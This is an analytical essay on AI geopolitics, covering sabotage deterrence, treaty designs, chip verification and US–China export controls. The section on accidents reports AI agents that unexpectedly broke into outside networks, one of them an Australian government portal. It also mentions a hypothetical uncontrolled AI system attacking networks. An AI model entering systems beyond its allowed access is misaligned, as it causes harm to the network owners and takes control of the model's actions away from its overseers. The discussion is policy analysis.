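| 10% | 60% | 30 | 45 | Hold back |

Attacking is worthwhile for the bloc only if the risk of war is below 11.25 per cent when the attack is certain to work, or below 6.25 per cent when it has a 60 per cent chance of working. No intelligence agency can estimate the risk of war that precisely, so two advisers with the same information could recommend opposite decisions, and the rival could not safely predict whose advice the bloc would follow.

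The bloc would accept a higher risk of war if it thought the loss was more likely. If its spies reported that a recursion was under way and the chance of the loss rose to 90 per cent, it would attack at any war risk below about 21 per cent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also think an attack would be most likely at this point. They are otherwise doubtful, both because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless is hard to imagine. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

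Leaders who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine would have little reason to attack. They expect AI to take over many human tasks without giving any state a decisive weapon. If they put the possible loss at 10, an attack would avert an expected loss of 5, which is no more than they would lose by attacking.

By the same inequality, small, secret operations are easier to justify. A covert cyberattack with a 1 per cent risk of war has a total expected loss of 9, so it is worth trying even with only a 20 per cent chance of success. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, ranks the options in much the same way in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security. He considers what the United States might do if China were about to reach human-level AI first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of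 AGI* quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Despite that article's headline, he calls physical attack the most dangerous option.

Cyberattacks aren't necessarily safe either. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that the United States could reject MAIM, promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its AI projects, and hide their progress. In the inequality, the promise would raise *w* and the protection would lower *s*, and both would discourage an attack. But the secrecy might raise *p*, because a rival that could see nothing would be more likely to assume the worst. This is Hendrycks and Khoja's main objection to a hidden and heavily protected race.

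### A third bloc

With three blocs, one may leave the attack to another. Suppose B and C both fear A's project, and each faces the 10 per cent war risk in the table. Attacking would spare B a loss of 50 but bring an expected loss of 45, leaving it 5 better off. If C attacked instead and B stayed out of any war, B would be 50 better off. B therefore does better to wait if it thinks C is more than 10 per cent likely to attack. C can reason the same way, so A may finish its project while both wait.

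A third bloc may also gain if the other two fight. A war between the United States and China could set back both countries' AI programmes and leave Russia better placed than before. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's work.

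C may be more willing to attack if A might blame another bloc. At a 15 per cent risk of war, C would hold back. But a 30 per cent chance that A would blame B instead would cut C's risk to 10.5 per cent. C's total expected loss would then be 47 (5 + 42), less than the 50 it would save, so it would attack. B would face a 4.5 per cent risk of a war it did nothing to start, an expected loss of 18.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. That is true when the developer is deciding whether to begin, but it doesn't help a government that has lost a data centre decide whom to punish.

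The third bloc could also be a target. If a group of middle powers built its own frontier model, and an attacker would lose only 100 in a war with the group, the attacker would break even at a 45 per cent risk of war. The bridge powers' joint project would therefore be more exposed to sabotage than an American or Chinese one, unless a nuclear power was willing to defend it.

States can also have motives for attacking data centres that are unrelated to superintelligence. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, but did not carry out the threat. A permissioned bloc that places the leader's computers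 in member countries also moves some of the danger there, so a member may want protection as well as chips in return.

### AI and nuclear deterrence

A country's nuclear weapons deter an attacker only if some of them would survive a surprise attack. Rendall and colleagues review the fear that advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. A bloc with either ability could threaten its rivals without fearing nuclear retaliation.

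The political scientist James Fearon is less worried. His essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Arithmetic partly supports him. If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, at least one survives about 65 per cent of the time. If the attacker's chance rises to 99 per cent, at least one still survives about 10 per cent of the time, and a single submarine could destroy many cities.

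But this assumes that each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others'. A new detection method might expose all ten at once, and their owner might not know that the method existed.

Deterrence through MAIM is difficult whether or not Fearon is right. If he is right, a country with a secure nuclear force could live beside a rival with superintelligence, so it would have less reason to risk a war over the rival's project. If he is wrong, the case for sabotage is much stronger, but the country would have to act while its own nuclear weapons could still protect it from retaliation. The period when an attack is most tempting could therefore be short, and leaders would have to decide quickly.

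A government that believed, even mistakenly, that its missiles were about to become useless might prepare to fire them sooner in a crisis. It might also hand part of the decision to AI, to be sure of responding in time. Several countries have given assurances about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. They point to the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, built to automate a launch, and think weaker states that are losing ground might want something similar. AI might reason more calmly than frightened officials, but it might also miss things that people grasp by intuition, and an adversary might find a way to manipulate it.

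### Accidents mistaken for attacks

The lowest steps of MAIM's ladder can be hard to tell apart from accidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, entered an Australian government portal. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their software unexpectedly broke into outside networks during internal tests.

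Australia is an American ally and one of the first signatories of Pax Silica, so its government had little reason to suspect a hostile act. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's portal instead, Chinese officials would have found an American company's system inside their network. The company would have called it an accident, but an American government that had ordered the intrusion would have said the same thing.

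How governments should react depends partly on how common such accidents are. Suppose a country suffers two deliberate intrusions and two accidental ones in a year, and can't tell them apart. Each has a 50 per cent chance of being deliberate. If accidental intrusions rise to 18 a year and deliberate ones stay at two, that chance falls to 10 per cent, and a government that retaliates only when the chance is above 30 per cent would hold back. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. This could make governments slower to assume an attack, but it would also make it easier for real attackers to pass off an intrusion as an accident.

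AI can also create a false alarm without anyone breaking into a network. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. As Biddle recounts from CNN's reporting, the report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle's claim in his title that AI "almost started" a war assumes a lot about how China would have responded, but the chatbot's error did reach a military operation before anyone stopped it.

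*Beyond the shadow war*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, calls for hotlines to deal with algorithmic false alarms of this kind. A channel like the one American and Chinese officials discussed in September would let a government explain an accident within hours. The other government would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, and logs or outside investigators would help with that more than a phone call.

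Some intrusions might come from an AI system that its developer could no longer control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence relies on an adversary who can perceive threats and weigh consequences, and that such a system may not do either in the ordinary way. The developer's government could still respond to threats, but it might be unable to stop the attack. Retaliation would then punish people who had as much reason as the victim to want the system shut down.

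### Resilience instead of threats

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, an approach inspired by developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, instead of threats of preventive war.

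Resilience gives a bloc less reason to attack. If better defences cut the loss that a bloc expected from a rival's breakthrough from 100 to 70, an attack would avert only 35. At a 10 per cent risk of war, the bloc would now hold back, and it could make that decision without seeing inside the rival's data centres. The same defences would also be useful against criminals and accidents.

Resilience would barely reduce the expected loss if superintelligence really could defeat any defence, the scenario of most concern in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM. The two strategies also conflict over whether to harden data centres. MAIM works only while AI projects remain easy to damage, so *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes hardening them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. A resilience strategy favours protecting them, which would discourage attacks on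 harmless and dangerous projects alike.

### What would show that deterrence works

A few years without a major attack would be very weak evidence that deterrence works. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 1 per cent if deterrence works and 5 per cent if it doesn't. Five years without an attack would be 95 per cent likely in the first case and 77 per cent likely in the second. Someone who started out 50 per cent confident that deterrence works should end up only about 55 per cent confident.

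The apparent calm may have causes other than deterrence. MIRI asked in 2025 why states weren't already using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. Perhaps they didn't yet believe that AI was dangerous enough. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they were right, China's restraint can be explained without fear of American sabotage. Covert sabotage would also be hard to count, since the victim might mistake it for a fault and the attacker would keep quiet.

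Better evidence would come from a government that had the chips and money for an alarming project and changed its plans after a rival's warning. It might postpone fully automated research or let inspectors into a data centre it had kept closed. Records of its discussions would need to show that fear of sabotage mattered more than cost or worries about losing control. Comparing projects would also help. If the government slowed work at exposed sites but continued similar work at protected ones, vulnerability would be the likely reason.

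Governments could also show that deterrence was failing by moving their most advanced work into hidden or fortified sites, or by rebuilding after each act of sabotage, as the players did in the tabletop exercises. Iran's strikes in the Gulf showed that data centres are easy to hit, but the strikes would support MAIM only if a government had given up a project because it expected a similar attack.

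## The case for a binding agreement between blocs

Under MAIM, each government has to guess what its rivals are building and how they will react to its own projects. Supporters of a binding agreement want the blocs to replace this guesswork by agreeing on limits to AI development, letting one another check compliance, and deciding in advance how to respond to a state that breaks the limits.

The case for a binding agreement starts from the claim that unrestrained rivalry has only three likely endings: one bloc comes to dominate the rest, a bloc that is about to lose starts a war, or somebody builds an AI system that nobody can control. Conjecture, a British AI company, reached these three outcomes when it modelled a race between superpowers for AI that could give its owner overwhelming military power. The modelling supports having an agreement but doesn't specify caps, inspectors or penalties.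 It also assumes that such an AI is possible. If it isn't, the blocs could compete for decades without reaching any of the three endings.

### What governments would limit

MIRI researchers have written the most detailed draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, released a rival proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A third approach, multi-sovereign control of compute, would put most frontier computing in a few secure facilities that an international organisation runs and member states can shut down.

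| | Cap | Inspectors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Size of training runs; research towards superintelligence | A coalition body, with separate American and Chinese checks | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Plan A | AI abilities, under a ceiling that rises over time | American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres | Destruction of the violator's data centres |
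| Multi-sovereign control | AI abilities, under adjustable thresholds | The international organisation and its members | Loss of access to compute, then shutdown or intervention |

MIRI's draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and could train freely below 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies have already completed. People could keep using existing models.

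Nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which ban training runs above a fixed size. Their limits run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold range. Scher and colleagues chose the low end because they think setting the cap too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

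The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 processors as powerful as Nvidia's H100 outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half capacity, together they would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

A fixed cap on computing would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a job that needs 10,000 processors today would need about 370 in three years. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, although they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Enforcement may be practical because perhaps only thousands or tens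 of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Plan A would slow AI development instead of halting it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes a ceiling on AI abilities that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

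The two plans differ partly because their designers worry about different failures. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt for decades if safety research took that long. The AI Futures Project fears the agreement would collapse before then. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. But a government that hurries because treaties are fragile could reach superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it.

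### Punishing a violator

Under MIRI's draft, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could disrupt a dangerous project if those failed. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a MIRI researcher listed destroying infrastructure as one possible measure.

Simple arithmetic explains why sanctions might not be enough. Let *q* be the chance that other states both detect and punish a violation, *G* the gain from getting away with it, and *P* the cost of the punishment. Cheating pays if:

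(1 − *q*) × *G* > *q* × *P*

With a gain of 100 and a loss of 50 from sanctions, *q* has to be above 67 per cent to deter cheating. If the gain is lasting dominance, worth 1,000, *q* has to be above 95 per cent. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone sees no gain from cheating and needs no deterrent, so the agreement would be much easier to keep if leaders shared that fear.

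Plan A makes the punishment much harsher. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes it, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, and their chips would run only while China kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. China's data centres would be in Canada and would need the same messages from the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the violator's data centres. Both countries would have agreed to this in advance, which is the main difference from MAIM.

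Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that the threat would remain effective. Plan A pauses progress in software but lets the world's compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle in which AI improves AI) about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The other side would have to notice and act within that time.

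If the United States cheated, China might also decide not to act, because it could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. Plan A leaves chip factories and robots equally exposed, to stop a violator from rebuilding, so most of both economies could be destroyed too. Each country would keep some older chips in storage, but the United States has far more of them, and Forethought calculates that China's compute would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. If China had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation but would act on it only half the time, *q* would be 45 per cent, too low to deter cheating in either of the examples above.

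Forethought would rather start by freezing hardware growth and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would be very reluctant to scrap chips they had already bought. The drawback is that software leaks more easily to hidden projects.

### Counting the chips

All these plans rely on controlling chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, explains that governments can detect, measure and restrict access to computing hardware because it is physical, while data and algorithms are easy to copy.

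New chips are the easier part because few companies make their essential components. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for example, produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and halt production if tracking failed.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5 per cent, which would still leave about 300,000, but it estimates that a secret programme using those chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence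 explosion.

Detection is weakest for small facilities. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with the processor speed assumed earlier.

| H100-class processors | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
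| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusually large for the building | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months |

A facility small enough to escape satellites could therefore break MIRI's cap within a month. A higher cap would be easier to enforce, but it would permit more dangerous AI development. Reaching 10²⁷ operations within a year would take about 63,000 processors, which would be difficult to hide, though Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out secret sites of even that size.

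### Inspecting the data centres

Inspections could start with methods that exist today, though they could only reveal violations, not prevent them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Auditors already have some experience of checking data centres by video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that American export controls could be a testing ground for treaty inspections. A newer idea is to ask a customer at short notice to return a randomly chosen chip, to show that it hasn't been smuggled elsewhere.

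Inspectors would also need to distinguish a banned training run from ordinary use of an existing model. They could measure power use and network traffic, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. Researchers have proposed many such methods but have not yet turned them into a finished system. Astral Codex Ten puts the technology for Plan A one to two years away. The most demanding level of AI audit, which includes surprise inspections and destructive tests of sample chips, is not yet feasible. If monitoring failed, inspectors could cut the power to the whole building. This method is crude but reliable, and it would also stop all legitimate work there.

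Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would build enforcement into the hardware. In a 2025 design by James Petrie and colleagues, a secure processor sits beside each AI chip and checks its activity against agreed rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects both. The secure processors could count the operations in a training run and stop it at the agreed cap, without showing inspectors the model or its data.

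FlexHEG could also enforce between rivals the multiparty control that Belfield describes for allies. Rivals would hold some of the keys and have to approve changes to the rules as well as large training runs. If the United States and China both had to sign every change, either could block a new rule that the other considered urgent.

FlexHEG is still a design. It would have to withstand a government that had the chips in its own buildings and years to attack them. Most chips in use also lack the necessary security features. Equipment outside the chips might be able to monitor them, but Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as an open question.

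Supporters of Plan A call its verification "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side tried its hardest to cheat. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each government would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the other's initial declaration of its chips, and believe that the inspectors weren't also spying. Friedman adds that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders or relative power have changed.

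Thorough monitoring also threatens privacy. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic points out that Plan A would let governments read almost everything people ask AI systems to do. It would also ban more advanced open-weight models, the fallback that many advocates of sovereignty rely on. A defender replies that the plan would still work if it dropped the ban and allowed much more private use.

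### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to far less than any of these plans requires. The measures that came out of their three-day summit in Washington in September 2026 do not limit what either country may build. The two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) adds that they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

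VOA reported that the incident channel was still not operational in mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not mention it opening in his reported remarks on the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen that month.

Bessent did describe a new understanding between the two leaders, telling CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this. The public evidence for the agreement is therefore mainly one American official's account.

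His wording also left the scope unclear. He spoke of "any military decisions" but also of "major" military actions and operations, which could leave smaller strikes to machines. It is also unclear what counts as involvement. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved, but may just accept the machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on such advice unless governments define which decisions people must make.

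Even this loose understanding could conflict with Plan A. Forethought suggests that if leaders might hesitate to punish a violator, highly reliable AI systems could be programmed to bomb the violator's data centres without human approval. That would be the kind of major military operation that Bessent said a person must approve.

### Would either power accept more?

Trump and Xi speak very differently about global rules. In Washington in September, Xi said that the United States and China had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that "we have to watch" the technology.

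Xi's position sounds closer to a binding agreement, but he did not offer a cap on training or access for foreign inspectors. The Shenzhen understanding suggests that Trump's rejection of global regulation doesn't necessarily rule out a bargain with China alone. MIRI's draft would require a much larger concession from him, because the United States would give up its lead. Bessent described keeping that lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

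A government that expects to lose the race has more reason to want an agreement. The AI Futures Project assumes that China will be well behind by 2029 and will welcome an enforced tie. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is less sure, because he puts the American lead at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, electricity and industrial robots. Chinese leaders who expect to catch up may see no need for such an invasive deal. The plan's defender agrees, but replies that American leaders would then have more reason to want one. The best time for an agreement may be when neither side is confident of winning.

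American leaders could also be reluctant to agree to Plan A because they fear what would follow if it collapsed. The plan would make new algorithms public and let China nearly catch up in compute. If the deal then broke down, China would start the next race in a much stronger position than it has today.

Both governments would also want a way to settle disputes before anyone bombed a data centre. In Plan A's scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban. The critic objects that an agreement should replace this sort of bargaining with a procedure. The defender answers that even an unstructured deal would improve on the present, and invites better ideas. MIRI's draft includes a dispute process, but its governing council would begin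 with only two members, so neither could outvote the other.

### Can narrow cooperation survive rivalry?

Max (2025) argues in *High vs. Low AGI* that rivals may be able to cooperate on technical matters without settling their larger conflict. The paper distinguishes "low politics", such as trade and technical standards, from "high politics", which concerns national survival. People who solve practical problems together know their counterparts and deal with specifics, while leaders facing a distant adversary rely more on general ideas about its intentions. Max therefore expects AI governance to fragment, with cooperation on safety protocols continuing alongside an arms race in military AI.

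Max's main example is trade between the European Union and Russia, which continued while their security relations deteriorated. It supports the claim that cooperation can survive rivalry for years, but he acknowledges that European gas purchases did not change Russia's strategic aims. After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides deliberately cut much of that trade.

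The incident channel suits this kind of cooperation. Engineers could exchange facts about a runaway system without trusting each other's governments, and both countries would benefit even if they went on competing. A cap on training is different because it would restrict what they are competing over.

Max argues that practical cooperation rarely changes how leaders see an adversary, which is a problem for MIRI's plan to build up to a treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. If he is right, years of useful incident reports could prevent misunderstandings without making a cap more likely. A shared catastrophe, or strong evidence that one was near, would be more likely to change leaders' minds. The reporting channel would still be valuable for peace, even if it did little for balance or control.

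### States outside the deal

A deal between the United States and China would leave everyone else free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. They conclude that a two-power agreement without global enforcement would fail.

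They expect most other states to join once the two strongest powers lead the coalition. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure, while holdouts could face export controls and sanctions. Plan A offers other countries data centres, AI services and a share of the wealth, but hardly any say in the rules. The coalition would be a permissioned bloc with two leaders. It could be harder to resist than either existing bloc, because a swing state such as Kazakhstan could no longer turn to China if the United States refused it chips, or to the United States if China refused.

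Denying other countries a vote would also become harder to justify as their computing power grew. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. If Europe reached the frontier, it would have to put its data centres within reach of both powers. Forethought points out that the United States might then have to rely on China to destroy some of them. China could instead cheat with Europe, and the United States couldn't stop them.

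Multi-sovereign control avoids this by giving every member some power to stop dangerous work, but it also creates more ways to stop safe work. If each member has a 2 per cent chance a year of ordering a shutdown by mistake or for political reasons, the chance of at least one needless shutdown is about 4 per cent a year with two members and about 18 per cent with ten. Requiring any two of the ten to agree would cut that to under 2 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but a member that was the only one to detect a real violation could not stop it alone.

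## Can a bloc keep its rivals from catching up?

No treaty limits what China may build, so the United States tries to hold it back by denying it advanced chips. The case for a permissioned bloc depends on this working, because a lead that disappeared within a few months would leave little time for safety work. Advocates of sovereign stacks expect the restrictions to fail because they think a country that can't buy the best chips will make its own, rent them abroad or copy models that others trained on them.

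Both sides could be partly right, because "catching up" can mean overtaking the leader or gaining the abilities the leader already has. A rival that stays six months behind never overtakes, but it gains every dangerous ability half a year later. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, draws this conclusion about the most worrying American models of 2026. Exclusion can therefore delay a rival, but it probably can't permanently stop a determined one from gaining an ability.

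### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has now. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment separated public tests, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones, as Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports.

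Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the result of Epoch AI's comparison between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

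| Who measured | Period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | most of 2025 | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | 6–10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | mid-2026 | the same | 4–7 months |
| Ihle | before June 2026 | Chinese and American models, public tests | 4–6 months |
| Ihle | before June 2026 | Chinese and American models, private tests | 8–10 months |
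| Mozilla | September 2026 | open and closed models | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | autumn 2026 | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. Ihle suspects that Chinese developers "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to, which would raise their scores on published questions. An American government study in May 2026 found a gap similar to the one Ihle found on his private tests. Mozilla's figure is the lowest single estimate, but Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. Six to ten months is probably a better estimate for late 2026 than four.

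It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. In Mozilla's data, which ended on 1 September, the best open model was three points behind the leader on an index of AI ability from the research firm Artificial Analysis. By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 65 points to 47. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, so the two results aren't comparable. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the gap could grow to nine months.

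All these figures compare released models. If American companies test their models for longer before release than their rivals do, the gap in what each side can build is larger than the gap in what each has released.

### What a lead in compute is worth

The gap is small considering how much more compute the United States has. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16 to one. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* draws on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow American ones closely. Together these figures suggest that 16 times the compute gives a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies close about half of it through distillation and other kinds of imitation.

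One way to test the estimate is to work out how fast AI would have to progress for it to be true. "Effective compute" is the processing power that goes into a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If 13 months of progress are equivalent to 16 times as much effective compute, the growth in 12 months is:

16^(12/13) ≈ 13

Effective compute would therefore have to grow about 13-fold a year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, which would account for a factor of three. The computing used in the largest training runs would have to grow by the remaining factor of 4.3 each year. Abecassis and colleagues project that spending on a leading run will grow about 2.4-fold a year, so each dollar would have to buy about 1.8 times as much computing every year.

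Chips have usually improved more slowly than that. If effective compute grew only eightfold a year, a 16-fold advantage would amount to 16 months, and imitation would recover more than half of the lead.

The compute ratio is an even larger source of doubt. The national shares that Abecassis and colleagues estimated for November 2025 give a ratio of only five to one. At 13-fold annual growth, five times the compute is worth about seven and a half months. That is barely longer than the gap Epoch measured, so imitation would have recovered only about a month of the lead. The ratio may have risen since then, or the two estimates may count different chips. Until somebody reconciles the estimates, the claim that distillation recovers half the lead remains uncertain.

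National totals also don't show how much compute goes into each side's largest training run, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much each route around the controls affects the American lead. At 13-fold annual growth, doubling China's compute would cut the lead by a little over three months, while reducing China's compute by a quarter would add about six weeks.

### Chips sold under licence

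The American government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the early controls by the American think tank CSIS, finds that officials underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips and relied too heavily on limiting interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Manufacturers could understate this speed or let customers adjust it after the sale.

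RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticises officials for taking months to stop sales of chips suited to running models, but concludes that export controls have still slowed China substantially. It argues that the controls affect the whole industry more than individual training runs. A company may find enough chips for one large run but not enough for experiments and for serving customers, so one impressive Chinese model is weak evidence that the controls have failed.

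In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the main conditions. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the American government collects a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the country for export.

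By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. The figures come from a congressional report summarised in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Tencent received permission to buy 150,000 chips, even though the Pentagon had listed it in January 2025 as a company linked to the Chinese military.

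Few of the approved H200 chips arrived quickly. Only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong by mid-July, according to Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The Chinese government was also limiting imports. By August it had begun to admit some H200s case by case, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). About 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in November, Financial Express reports.

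Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In late November the US still allowed American companies to sell H200s to China under licence, but not Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions were necessary.

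### Chips made in China

Limiting chip imports gives Chinese chipmakers customers, so the Chinese government has a reason to do it even while its AI companies are short of compute. James reports that these chipmakers are taking over the Chinese market. But a protected company can win its home market with a much worse product, so market share doesn't show how good the chips are.

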